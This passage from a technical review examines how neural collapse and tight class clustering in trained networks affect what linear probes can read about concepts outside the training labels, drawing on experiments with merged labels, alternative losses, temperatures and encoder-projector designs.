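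Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, showed that this pattern depends heavily on how the network was trained. They trained 64 networks, most of them on 100 ImageNet classes, and fitted 8,604 probes. They tested each network on its training classes and eight other datasets, with subjects such as flowers, birds, aircraft and pets. For each dataset, they divided the accuracy at the second-to-last layer by the accuracy at the best layer, so 100% means that accuracy on the new classes never fell.

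On average across the new datasets, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80% of their best accuracy. Another 13 retained between 80% and 90%, eight between 90% and 95%, and only four retained 95% or more. Several choices made a large difference:

- Training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images raised the average from 64% to 78%.
- Increasing the depth of a VGG network from 11 to 17 layers lowered it from 89% to 69%.
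- Spreading the same 10,000 training images over 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel.

Every network they trained on CIFAR had a tunnel, which may explain why the earlier study always found one. They then tested eight widely used networks pretrained on all thousand ImageNet classes. Most had no tunnel, and the two versions of ResNet-50 had weak ones. This is encouraging for people who probe large vision networks, but only three of the eight were trained with labels. Of those three, the vision transformer and the ConvNeXt had no tunnel, and two networks are weak evidence that large supervised classifiers in general keep other concepts readable in their last layers.

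Harun and colleagues also found that how well a layer separates the training labels is a poor guide to which layer works best for other classes. In a 17-layer VGG network trained on images 32 pixels wide, accuracy on other datasets began to decline at layer 9, but the probe for the training labels did not reach 95% of its final accuracy until layer 14. With images 224 pixels wide, the decline began at layer 13.

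The two groups also got opposite results on whether the tunnel helps recover accuracy on classes that a network learned earlier and then partly forgot. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. A new linear classifier for the first five reached 74% accuracy from the layers before the tunnel, but only 56% when the activations first passed through the tunnel. Harun and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. With the larger images, accuracy on the first set recovered to 57% with the tunnel and 52% without it, so the late layers of that network held information useful for recognizing the old classes.

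When a linear probe's accuracy falls, the information may be gone, or it may only have become non-linear. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) compares linear and non-linear probes on networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using data that differ from the training data. Non-linear probes did better, particularly at the third-to-last layer. At the last layer, their advantage varied between runs and was small or absent on average. This suggests that the last layer had lost information that intermediate layers still held, although a stronger probe might find some of it there.

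In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) found that probes on deeper layers of pretrained vision transformers perform worse mainly because the new images differ from those used in pretraining. The best place to probe within a block also depended on the size of this difference. When it was large, probes worked best on activations inside the feedforward network, which processes each image patch separately. When it was small, they worked best on the normalised output of the attention module, which combines information from different patches.

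No single depth is best for reading concepts outside the training labels. In small networks trained on few classes, these concepts tend to be most readable in the middle layers, at or before the point where the training labels become separable. In several large pretrained networks, readability keeps rising to the last layer or levels off. A peak in probe accuracy at one layer doesn't show that steering works best there.

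All these curves are for classes from other datasets, such as species of flower. They may not hold for attributes like colour, pose or background. These attributes vary among images of the same training class, so collapse could obscure them more than it obscures a new species of flower.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe can be accurate because it has memorised its examples or because it has found something that merely correlates with the concept. The accuracy curves so far don't rule out either explanation.

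A control task tests for memorisation. Researchers train the same kind of probe on the examples with random labels and compare its accuracy with the real probe's. If the two accuracies are similar, the real probe's accuracy is no evidence that the activations represent the concept. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements are meaningless when a probe can fit random labels, and they reduced the number of features partly to prevent this.

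Control tasks are especially useful when the same items recur in training and test data. For example, a control task for text can give every occurrence of a word the same random label. A probe that memorises words will then predict those labels in new sentences, so testing on held-out sentences would not reveal the memorisation. With photographs, random labels don't carry over to new images, and testing on held-out images already reveals most memorisation.

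*Probing the Probes* illustrates how easily a probe can fit its examples. The study used ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings, with 50 images containing each object and 50 without it. At the usual image size, the probed layer has 7 × 7 × 2,048 activations, or about 100,000 numbers per image. With so many dimensions and only 100 images per object, random labels would almost certainly be separable too, so we can't learn anything about the network from the fact that all 148 kinds of object were perfectly separable on these images. On held-out images, average accuracy was 81%, where guessing would give 50%.

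Perfect separability also leaves the probe's direction undetermined, because many boundaries fit the training images equally well. Without a penalty on large weights, the direction depends on the training algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin, while Adam, another common algorithm, gives noticeably different weights. Two researchers could probe the same activations, classify every training image correctly and still get different directions for "horse".

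A probe can score well on held-out images by relying on something else in the picture, such as a field behind the horse. To test for this, the study collected images without a horse that the first probe had mistaken for horses. It then trained a second probe to tell these mistakes from other images without a horse. Across concepts, probes trained this way identified the real concept with an average accuracy of 74%, even though they had never been given a labelled example of it. Their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with those of the original probes. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine similarity of 0.44.

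*Probing the Probes* concludes that ordinary probes rely heavily on such correlations. The experiment probably overstates this reliance, because the first probe selected the images for the second, so all of them lay far along the first probe's direction. A second probe trained to pick them out would recover part of that direction even if the first had found a pure "horse" direction and its mistakes were random noise. The result still shows that a probe can reach 74% accuracy without any correctly labelled example of the concept, so a score in that range is weak evidence that a probe has found the concept.

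The study proposes three other kinds of measure: hard accuracy, segmentation scores and robustness to augmentation. Hard accuracy tests a probe on difficult cases. For example, a horse probe that responds to fields should fail on horses indoors and on empty fields. Segmentation scores use the image collection's labels of which pixels belong to each object to show whether the probe responds to the horse or to its surroundings. Robustness to augmentation measures whether the probe still works when the image is altered, such as by moving the horse to another part of the picture. Probes that treated all positions alike, or that used the location of the object, consistently matched their concepts better.

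These results come from one layer of one network, so they don't show whether probes become more faithful to their concepts as clustering increases. One could find out by repeating the three measures at every layer, alongside D.

### Clustering as cause or by-product

Clustering and the separability of the training labels both increase with depth, but that doesn't show that one causes the other, because training on labels rewards both. A network could first make its classes separable and then cluster them because tighter clusters reduce the loss further.

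The tunnel effect fits that order. In VGG-19, the classes were almost as separable at layer 7, before the strongest compression, as at the output, so extreme clustering did not make them separable. Milder clustering in the first seven layers could still have helped, and measurements of finished networks can't rule this out.

Harun and colleagues came closer to an experiment, because they changed the training and observed the effect on probes. But more classes, larger images and random crops all change both what a network learns and how tightly it clusters the classes. To isolate the effect of clustering, one would have to change it more directly, for example through the loss, while keeping the data and architecture the same.

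## Experiments that withhold labels from the network

Researchers can also change what a network clusters by changing the labels while keeping the images and architecture the same. For example, they can merge cats and ships into one class, train a network on the merged labels, and check whether its activations still distinguish cats from ships. "Cat" and "ship" are then withheld labels, which the researchers know but never give to the network. If collapse makes the training labels easy to read by hiding everything else, withheld labels should become unreadable as the clusters tighten.

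### Destroyed, shrunken or unused

A withheld label can be hidden in three ways:

- Destroyed: the activations no longer depend on the label, so no probe can recover it, however powerful.
- Shrunken: the activations still depend on the label, but the difference is much smaller than the distance between training classes. A probe can read the label if the difference is large compared with the noise around it.
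- Unused: a probe can read the label, but the network's output does not depend on it.

A withheld label can still be easy to read from a network that looks almost fully collapsed, even if training has shrunk the gap between its subclasses. Suppose the means of two training classes are 10 apart, and each class contains two subclasses whose means are 0.2 apart. Within each subclass, the activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 100 directions. The CDNV of the two training classes is then 0.0005, which suggests almost complete collapse. But a boundary halfway between two subclasses is five standard deviations from each of their means, so it misclassifies only about three examples in ten million. If training shrinks the gap between subclasses and the noise around them by the same factor, the measured collapse increases but the subclasses stay just as readable.

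An ordinary probe might still miss the subclasses. To give two subclasses the same difference in score as the two training classes, its weight vector has to be 50 times as long, which multiplies a penalty on squared weights by 2,500. Rescaling the activations within one training class before fitting the probe can avoid this.

The last layer can encode a label that the network doesn't use. The predicted class depends only on the differences between class scores, so moving an activation at right angles to all the differences between class weights doesn't change the prediction. With five classes, those differences span at most four dimensions, while the last layer of ResNet-18 has 512. The remaining dimensions, at least 508, can hold information that a probe reads easily but the classifier doesn't use. At earlier layers, one can't tell from a single layer's weights whether the network uses a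 feature, so one has to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

### Ten kinds of image with five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu tested whether networks that had collapsed still encoded withheld labels. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: aeroplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. The classes were paired by number rather than by resemblance, and random pairs gave similar results. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it made no training errors, and used NC1 and NC2 to confirm that the activations were collapsing into five clusters arranged as a simplex.

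They then measured the average squared distance between activations for each pair of original classes. Under full collapse, the activations for an aeroplane would be as close to those for a dog as to those for another aeroplane. In the trained network, aeroplanes stayed closer to each other than to dogs. Images of the same original class clustered early in training, and the merged pairs came together only later.

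To find out how much of the original labels they could recover, they used a procedure that needs no original labels for training:

1. Within each merged class, reduce the activations of the training images to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
2. Split the points into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Use the resulting ten clusters as labels to train a linear probe on the full activations.
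4. Test the probe on new images, after matching the clusters to the original class names in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

The probe identified the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. A probe trained on the true labels did about equally well. If both kinds of image in each merged class had collapsed to the same point, no probe could have exceeded 50%. The differences between the original classes had therefore shrunk but remained readable, even on images the network had never seen. However, the procedure relied on knowing that each merged class contained two kinds of image, which one usually wouldn't know about a real network.

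The structure also remained after Yang and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs. It was visible in the distances between the original classes, and a plot of one merged class still showed two groups.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, splitting each class at random into two and training on 20 labels. The activations first gathered into ten clusters, one for each real class, and later moved towards 20. At the end, the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes. The separation between the halves must come from memorised training images, since there is no way to tell from a new image which half it would belong to. In both versions, the activations first reflected the structure of the images, and the influence of the labels grew later without fully replacing it.

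### Where the fine structure is weaker

A network might separate cats from ships more easily than two breeds of cat, because cats and ships look very different. Yang and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-100, whose classes come in 20 official groups of five related classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 groups and plotted the activations with t-SNE. Bicycles and motorcycles were mixed but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed, while the other three classes in their group were easier to tell apart. When they merged the 100 classes at random instead, the classes within each group were much better separated.

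Collapse therefore seems most likely to hide distinctions between similar things. But two classes that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may still be separable in 512 dimensions, so the plots don't show that the network lost the distinction between bicycles and motorcycles.

The architecture matters too. DenseNet-121 gave results like those of ResNet-18, but in VGG-18 the distances between activations did not distinguish the original classes within a pair, even early in training. Yang and colleagues could not explain this exception. It is especially puzzling because Hui and colleagues found that a smaller VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 kept noticeable variance within its classes. If both results hold for VGG networks in general, the leftover variance must be mostly noise, and its size is a poor guide to how much information it carries.

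### Why training can separate examples with the same label

Yang and colleagues also proved that gradient descent can produce this structure in a small network with one hidden layer. The data come from four normally distributed clusters whose means are at right angles. Clusters 1 and 2 share the label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 share the label −1. After a certain number of training steps, there is a high probability that the hidden activations of two examples from cluster 1 are far more similar than those of one example from cluster 1 and one from cluster 2.

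The difference starts with the random initial weights, which give each hidden unit a small positive or negative response to each cluster. For clusters 1 and 2, training strengthens positive responses, and the larger ones grow faster, while negative responses stay small. About a quarter of the units start out positive for cluster 1 and negative for cluster 2, so they come to respond mainly to cluster 1. Another quarter come to respond mainly to cluster 2. The network's output is the sum of all its hidden activations, so the label determines what they should add up to but not which units should contribute.

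The theorem applies only when the number of input dimensions is much larger than the cube of the number of examples, so 100 examples would require well over a million dimensions. The proof also covers only an early stage of training, before the responses of the hidden units grow large. It explains how the structure arises but doesn't show whether the structure survives in the terminal phase, when collapse occurs.

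### Collapse and fine-tuning

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran measured something else and reached a more pessimistic conclusion about collapse. They trained ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks on five image datasets for 80,000 steps each, then divided the variance within classes by the variance between class means, separately for training and test images. To test for the weak form of collapse, they also grouped the test activations with k-means and measured the distance to the nearest cluster centre, so an image close to the wrong centre still counted as collapsed. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this second measure was lower than the first, but neither approached zero on test images.

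When the researchers increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the variance fell on test images and rose on training images. They expect that training for long enough would bring the variance on training images to zero, however many images there are.

Hui and colleagues withheld the detailed labels and trained each network on only two classes. One network learned to distinguish odd from even digits, using 1,000 images from MNIST. Another learned to distinguish animals from objects, using 20,000 CIFAR-10 images of four kinds of animal and four kinds of object. They saved copies of each network at different stages of training. They then fine-tuned each copy, training all its layers further on the original labels for the ten digits or eight kinds of image. The more collapsed a copy was on its training data, the lower its final accuracy on new images.

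This shows that collapsed networks made worse starting points, but it does not establish that they had lost information about the withheld labels, because fine-tuning can rebuild a missing feature or make poor use of an existing one. The more collapsed copies had also usually trained for longer, which may have changed other things, such as the size of their weights. Linear probes would have measured readability more directly, but Hui and colleagues left those results out because the probes performed much worse than fine-tuning.

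The two studies are compatible. Hui and colleagues measured how much spread remains on new images and how well a network adapts to a new task. Yang and colleagues measured what can be learned from the remaining spread. That spread never vanished, so the 20% ceiling doesn't rule out a probe that reaches 93%.

Hui and colleagues also made the withheld labels harder to preserve than Yang and colleagues did, by grouping four similar kinds of image under one label instead of pairing unrelated kinds. The results on CIFAR-100 suggest that similar kinds end up closer together. Fitting probes to each saved network would show whether the original labels become less readable as the clusters tighten, or only less useful for fine-tuning.

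### Similarity that appears early and then fades

Withheld structure that survives for 1,000 epochs could still disappear later. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this possibility in small language models. A language model learns to predict the next word, so that word is the training label. Long passages almost never occur twice, so most appear with only one label. Neural collapse theory then predicts that passages with different next words end up equally far apart, however similar their meanings are, but language models clearly represent such similarities.

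Zhao and colleagues invented three artificial languages. In the simplest, each input consists of an identification number, a colour and a shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle", and the correct next word is a single symbol for "red circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight labels, and there are 800 inputs. The labels don't show that red circles have more in common with red squares than with blue stars.

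They trained transformers with one to eight layers and compared the similarities between last-layer activations with two predictions. If the network organises its activations by colour and shape, two inputs should be most similar when they share both, less similar when they share one, and least similar when they share neither. If only the labels matter, inputs with the same label should be similar, and all pairs with different labels should be equally dissimilar. After 30 epochs, the largest model closely matched the prediction from colour and shape. By 10,000 epochs, it matched that prediction less closely and the prediction from labels more closely.

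Larger models generally showed both stages more clearly, so the early similarity was not just due to having too few dimensions to keep eight classes apart. When Zhao and colleagues compared only inputs with different labels, similarity by shared colour or shape still rose early and then fell, so the pattern was also not just due to inputs with the same label clustering together.

The other two languages are closer to real ones. In one, the categories of the subject and the verb together determine which objects can follow. In the other, nested brackets determine which earlier word sets the category of the next word. The models again passed through a stage in which their activations followed these categories. In the language with brackets, this stage came later, and faint traces of the categories were still visible in the activations after 10,000 epochs, especially in narrow models.

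Zhao and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a much simpler model, which adds up a learned vector for each input word, rescales the sum to length 1 and classifies the result. Inputs that contain the same colour word share one of these vectors, so an update for a red circle can also change the activation for a red square. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the first training step pushes together the activations of inputs that share a colour or shape, whereas at the best possible solution the similarity between activations depends only on the labels. Without the rescaling, the model settles into an arrangement by colour and shape, so whether the early structure fades can depend on a small detail of the architecture.

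This limits what we can conclude from the experiment with merged CIFAR-10 classes. Zhao and colleagues interpret that kind of structure as temporary, something a network with enough capacity eventually loses. Yang and colleagues claimed only that it survives a normal amount of training. Yang and colleagues' results show that a network can satisfy the usual measures of collapse and still encode withheld labels, but not that it would encode them indefinitely.

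Epoch counts are a poor basis for comparing the two studies. Zhao and colleagues updated the weights once per epoch in the first language, so 10,000 epochs amount to 10,000 updates. With batches of 128 images, 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 amount to about 390,000 updates. But 800 short inputs are far easier to fit than 50,000 photographs, so a network may collapse on them after far fewer updates.

The withheld labels also differ in kind, since "cat" and "ship" divide a training class while "red" combines four whole classes. The simplex calculations showed that a probe can still separate any group of classes from the rest after full collapse. The network therefore keeps "red" when its activations stop being similar by colour, but it loses the similarity that would have shown that it treats red things alike.

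Probing for "dark red" against "light red" would match the CIFAR-10 experiment more closely, because both shades occur under the same label. Variation within labels did shrink in the models of Zhao and colleagues, but a probe might still be able to distinguish the shades.

Earlier layers sometimes retain structure that is missing from the last layer. In the colour and shape language, inputs that shared a factor could still have similar representations in the early and middle layers, while the last layer grouped inputs by label. In the other two languages, the upper layers often showed both kinds of structure. Hui and colleagues saw a related trend in a small network with three hidden layers, where the last hidden layer collapsed first and most strongly, and the first collapsed least. They describe this result as preliminary.

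### Features that training suppresses

Labels can also omit whole properties of an image, such as its colour and texture when a network is trained to recognise shapes. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours in all combinations. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one of the three properties, with the other two unrelated to the label. They then fitted linear probes for all three properties to the upper layers of both the trained networks and untrained ones.

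Probes could already read all three properties to some degree from the untrained networks. Colour was the easiest, followed by shape and then texture. Training made the labelled property easier to read, unless probe accuracy was already at the maximum. It made the other two harder to read than in the untrained network, although probes for them still did better than guessing. In AlexNet, the accuracy of those probes fell from layer to layer towards the output.

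A network can suppress a property even when it is useful for the task. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly readable in the trained AlexNet, while shape was less readable than in the untrained network at two of the layers tested. When one property predicted the label perfectly and another predicted it only partly, the network usually suppressed the less predictive one or left it unchanged. The less predictive property became slightly more readable only when the two properties matched in 90% of images.

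In a separate experiment without images, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network strings of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits determined an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute. The other half determined a hard feature, which requires a non-linear combination and matched the label 90% of the time. Even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard one.

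This experiment also shows that a network can leave a readable feature unused. When the easy feature had no relation to the label, probes could still read it fairly well, but tests in which only one feature was informative showed that the network relied on the hard feature. Probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network relied on it, and non-linear probes did little better. In the other cases, the network may never have computed the hard feature, so the probe results do not show that it destroyed the feature. Probes could still recover individual digits with about 80% accuracy. But recovering two digits with that accuracy and independent errors is enough to tell whether they are equal only 68% of the time, and combinations of more digits are even harder to recover.

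### Attributes that nobody asked for

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, describe almost the opposite problem, in which a network reveals private information that its task doesn't require. They trained networks on simple labels, then tried to predict other attributes of new inputs from the last hidden layer. The table compares the accuracy of these predictions with that of always guessing the most common value.

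| Training label | Withheld attribute | Guessing | Prediction from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | Race | 43% | 62% |
| Gender of a face | Identity, among 500 people | 1% | 34% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene, among 365 | 1% | 31% |
| Age of a tweet's author | Author, among 151 people | 7% | 38% |
| Score of a review | Author, among 137 people | 16% | 33% |

Most of these results would be impossible if the networks had fully collapsed on new images. If every image mapped to one of two points, "indoor" or "outdoor", accuracy for types of scene would be under 3%, and the same limit applies to predicting identity from a network trained on two gender labels. But these networks had trained for only 30 epochs, so they may have been far from collapse on their training data too. The predictions also came from a small neural network, so the attributes were readable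 but not necessarily linearly separable.

Song and Shmatikov call this effect "overlearning", while Hermann and Lampinen speak of suppression. Both descriptions can be true of the same network, because an attribute can be predicted from its activations more accurately than by guessing but less accurately than before training. Doing better than guessing doesn't show that the network has learned the attribute, since some of the information may have passed through from the input. For example, Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, which gave the networks no examples from which to learn differences between races, and could still predict race from the activations with 61 to 62% accuracy.

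Other evidence suggests that training did contribute something. Song and Shmatikov fine-tuned the gender classifier to identify people, using 4% as much data as in the original training. It was 15 percentage points more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same data. Fine-tuning also beat training from scratch on the other tasks, except the one that used medical records, where the results were mixed.

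They also tried to remove the withheld attributes by adding a penalty during training. One such method reduced accuracy on scene type from 31% to 2%, close to guessing, while accuracy on the indoor and outdoor labels fell by less than two points. The same method reduced accuracy on identity from 34% to 11%, though a further transformation of the activations raised it back to 16%. Training can therefore nearly destroy a withheld attribute at the last layer, but here that took an objective designed for the purpose.

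### What a last-layer probe can miss

Two networks trained on the same labels can represent their inputs differently. In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) trained two copies of LeNet, an early convolutional network, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. One copy started from random weights, and the other started from a network that had already learned to recognise all ten digits. Probes for "even" and "odd" gave nearly the same results for both networks across the layers. Probes for the ten digits gave clearly different results, because the second network still grouped its activations by digit. Probing only for the training labels would have missed this difference.

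An auditor who checks a network for unwanted features faces the same problem, usually without knowing the right labels. Vu and colleagues cite a finding that CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, based some of its classifications on a hospital-specific metal token in the image. A network can detect such a token in an early layer and convert it into evidence for pneumonia before the last layer. If the last layer then collapsed to one point for each diagnosis, a probe there might do no better than chance at telling which patients with the same predicted diagnosis had the token in their X-rays, even though the token had determined some of those predictions.

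Finding a feature at the last layer does not prove there is a problem either, because the classifier may ignore it. An auditor could test whether a network relies on the token by removing it from the images and checking whether the diagnoses change. The auditor would also have to probe earlier layers to find features that the last layer no longer shows. Other layers may still contain a feature that someone has tried to remove. After Song and Shmatikov suppressed identity at one of the last layers of their gender classifier, they could still use other layers to build an identity classifier that was more accurate than one trained from scratch.

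Fitting probes separately within each predicted class also helps, because a probe for the hospital then can't rely on the diagnosis. Comparing the probe's accuracy with that of a probe on an untrained network would help show whether training strengthened or suppressed the feature.

All of this requires the auditor to suspect a particular feature and to have labels for it. *Representation biases* (2025) warns of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers concentrate on features that produce strong signals in the activations and overlook others that also affect behaviour. Studying the easily detected features is worthwhile because they do influence what a model does, but it gives an incomplete picture.

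Clustering the activations can sometimes reveal a problem that nobody thought to label. Vu and colleagues grouped CheXNet's pneumonia predictions by the activations of selected units. Overall, 60.6% of these predictions were correct, but in one group of 150 images only 36.7% were. The method does not by itself show what the images in a group have in common, and it can only find groups that are still distinct in the activations. Judging by the bicycles and motorcycles, subgroups that closely resemble each other are the least likely to stay distinct.

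## Experiments that make the clustering stronger or weaker

To test whether clustering itself makes other concepts easier or harder to read, researchers have to vary how tightly a network clusters while keeping the labels the same, because merging or splitting labels changes which activations cluster together. They can train networks on the same images with different losses or architectures and measure how tightly the training classes cluster in each. They then freeze the networks and fit probes for labels that weren't used to train them. If tight clusters make concepts in general easier to read, the probes should do better on the more tightly clustered networks.

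### Nine losses on the same photographs

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses. One loss was the usual cross-entropy, called "softmax" below. The others change the target scores, penalise large scores or weights, randomly drop activations, or rescale the activations or scores. The researchers then fitted linear probes to the last-layer activations for eight other datasets: the two CIFAR collections and six that cover dishes, birds, scenes, car models, pet breeds and flowers.

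Their measure of clustering uses the cosine distance between two activations, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them:

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

Here d_within is the average distance between images of the same class, and d_total is the average distance between any two images. R² is 0 if the classes do not cluster at all and 1 if all activations of a class point in the same direction.

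| Loss | Class separation (R²) | ImageNet accuracy | Cars, linear probe | Pets, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.349 | 77.0% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Sigmoid | 0.427 | 77.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 77.5% | 54.7% | 92.6% |
| Score normalisation | 0.517 | 77.8% | 45.4% | 92.0% |
| Extra weight penalty | 0.572 | 77.7% | 50.3% | 92.4% |
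| Score penalty | 0.601 | 77.7% | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Every alternative loss clustered the training classes more tightly than softmax did, and all except squared error were significantly more accurate on ImageNet. Transfer accuracy mostly fell. Compared with softmax, cosine softmax gained 0.9 percentage points on ImageNet but lost almost 24 points at identifying car models. Averaged over the eight transfer datasets, probe accuracy was about 76% for softmax, 66% for cosine softmax and 48% for squared error. Across the losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

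The pattern also held for chest X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. On a held-out set of about 22,000 X-rays, a probe on a softmax network ranked a random patient with fluid around the lungs above a random patient without it 81% of the time. The figure was 77% for a network trained with cosine softmax and 70% for one trained with squared error.

Squared error transferred worst by a wide margin and did not have the best ImageNet accuracy, so tighter clustering does not reliably help even with the original task. Squared error may transfer poorly because it pushes the score of the right class towards one fixed number and every other score towards zero. This trains the network to give a cat that looks a little like a dog the same thousand scores as any other cat. Softmax does much less to remove such differences once the cat score is far ahead, so the activations can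 retain more of the resemblance.

Kornblith and colleagues measured how similarly the layers of different networks arrange the same images. They found consistent differences between losses only in the last third of the network, from about the 13th of its 16 blocks. Fine-tuning changes those layers most, which probably explains why the accuracy gap between losses almost disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole network on each new task. Softmax and cosine softmax then both reached 91.3% on cars, and they averaged 86.2% and 85.1% over the eight datasets. Most of the remaining difference came from photographs of scenes, where softmax reached 63.4% and cosine softmax 56.9%. If the early layers are as similar across losses as they appear, probing one of them should avoid most of the harm from tight clustering in the last layers.

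The late layers may have only shrunk the differences between models of car until the probe could not distinguish them from noise, so the lower probe accuracy does not prove that these layers destroyed the missing information. The penalty on large probe weights is unlikely to account for most of the 24-point drop, because the researchers tuned its strength on held-out images.

The networks also still misclassified 6 to 8% of their training images. Neural collapse begins once a network has stopped making such errors, so the experiment compares degrees of clustering well short of collapse.

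### One loss at eight temperatures

Losses can differ in more ways than how tightly they cluster the classes. For a closer comparison, Kornblith and colleagues trained networks with cosine softmax at eight settings of a single number, the temperature τ. In this loss, the score of class c depends on the angle between its weight vector and the activation:

score_c = cos(w_c, h)/τ + b_c

A higher temperature forces tighter clusters because the cosine can't exceed 1. Suppose an activation has a cosine of 0.2 with its own class's weights and is at right angles to the weights of the other 999 classes, and ignore the offsets. At τ = 0.01, the correct class already gets a probability of almost 100%, so training barely moves the activation further. At τ = 0.08, the same activation gives the correct class a probability of only about 1%. That probability reaches its maximum of 99.6% only when the activation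 points exactly along its class's weights, so training keeps pulling the activations of all the class's images towards that direction.

| Temperature | Class separation (R²) | ImageNet accuracy | Cars | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.236 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 93.6% | 91.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.358 | 77.0% | 58.5% | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| 0.04 | 0.562 | 77.6% | 45.1% | 82.2% | 91.7% |
| 0.06 | 0.693 | 77.5% | 33.3% | 72.7% | 91.0% |
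| 0.08 | 0.770 | 77.6% | 25.7% | 63.2% | 89.3% |

Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left accuracy on ImageNet, the original task, unchanged but reduced accuracy on cars from 45% to 26%. The networks had the same data, architecture and type of loss, so this is strong evidence that something closely tied to clustering harms transfer.

Comparing the two tables supports this. At a temperature of 0.02, cosine softmax produced almost the same class separation as ordinary softmax (0.358 and 0.349), the same ImageNet accuracy and similar accuracy on cars (58.5% and 60.3%). So two rather different losses transferred about equally well when they clustered the classes about equally tightly.

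### A loose layer and a tight layer in one network

Tight clusters do help with some tasks. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) studies two tasks that seem to need opposite kinds of activations, transferring to new classes and detecting unfamiliar inputs (images that belong to none of the training classes). Its network has an encoder for transfer, which clusters its activations weakly, followed by a two-layer projector for detection, which clusters them strongly. A classifier on top of the projector predicts the training classes. Self-supervised methods often use a similar division.

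To keep the encoder's activations apart, they added a penalty to the loss:

−(1/N) Σ log (distance from activation n to its nearest neighbour)

The sum runs over the N images in a batch, the set that the network processes together in one training step, after rescaling each activation to length 1. As two activations approach each other, the logarithm of their distance falls towards negative infinity, so the penalty grows without limit as a class collapses to a point. The encoder also used a method that treats each image separately instead of batch normalisation, which relies on statistics from the other images in the batch. The projector had weights fixed to simplex ETFs before training and an output rescaled to length 1, both of which strengthened collapse.

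The experiments used several architectures, trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on eight other datasets. The table shows the results for VGG17, a convolutional network, with an ordinary version for comparison.

| | Ordinary network | Encoder | Projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC1 (lower means more collapsed) | 0.766 | 2.175 | 0.393 |
| Error on the training classes | 12.18% | 15.52% | 12.62% |
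| Average transfer error | 49.54% | 41.85% | 66.36% |
| Unfamiliar images accepted as familiar | 94.92% | 87.62% | 65.10% |

Linear probes for new classes did far better on the encoder than on the projector, but the projector was better at classifying the training classes and detecting unfamiliar images. To test detection, Harun and colleagues computed a familiarity score from each image's class scores and set a threshold that 95% of images from the training classes pass. The ordinary network did no better than a random score, which would also let 95% of unfamiliar images pass. With the projector, 65% of unfamiliar images passed. One likely reason is that tight clusters leave most of the space between them empty, so an unfamiliar image that lands there is easy to recognise. But not all unfamiliar images land there, since 99% of aircraft images still passed.

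Comparing the encoder with the projector overstates the effect of clustering on transfer, because the two also differ in depth. The projector receives only what the encoder passes on, and training adapts its output to the 100 classes. Comparing whole networks is fairer, but the results are mixed. The new design reduced transfer error by 7.7 percentage points in VGG17 and by 1.7 in ResNet-18. In a small vision transformer, the encoder's NC1 was 5.769, compared with 2.467 in the ordinary version, but transfer error stayed at about 52.6%.

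Even in VGG17, weaker clustering may not explain most of the gain. Transfer error rose by 10 points when Harun and colleagues put batch normalisation back into the encoder, but by only 2.7 when they removed the penalty on close neighbours. The penalty targets clustering directly, whereas batch normalisation can harm transfer in another way, because its statistics come from the training images and may not suit new ones. The researchers give this as a reason for replacing it.

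Their test of squared error also shows that the loss affects transfer in some way that NC1, a measure of the overall degree of collapse, does not capture. An encoder trained with squared error was slightly less collapsed than one trained with cross-entropy (NC1 of 2.267 against 2.175), yet its transfer error was 59.56% instead of 41.85%. For example, two networks could keep the same amount of variation within classes, but one might keep differences between models of car and the other mostly noise.

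### The case that collapse helps

Galanti and colleagues argued that neural collapse carries over to new classes, and that this explains why a network trained on many classes can learn new ones from a handful of examples (few-shot learning).

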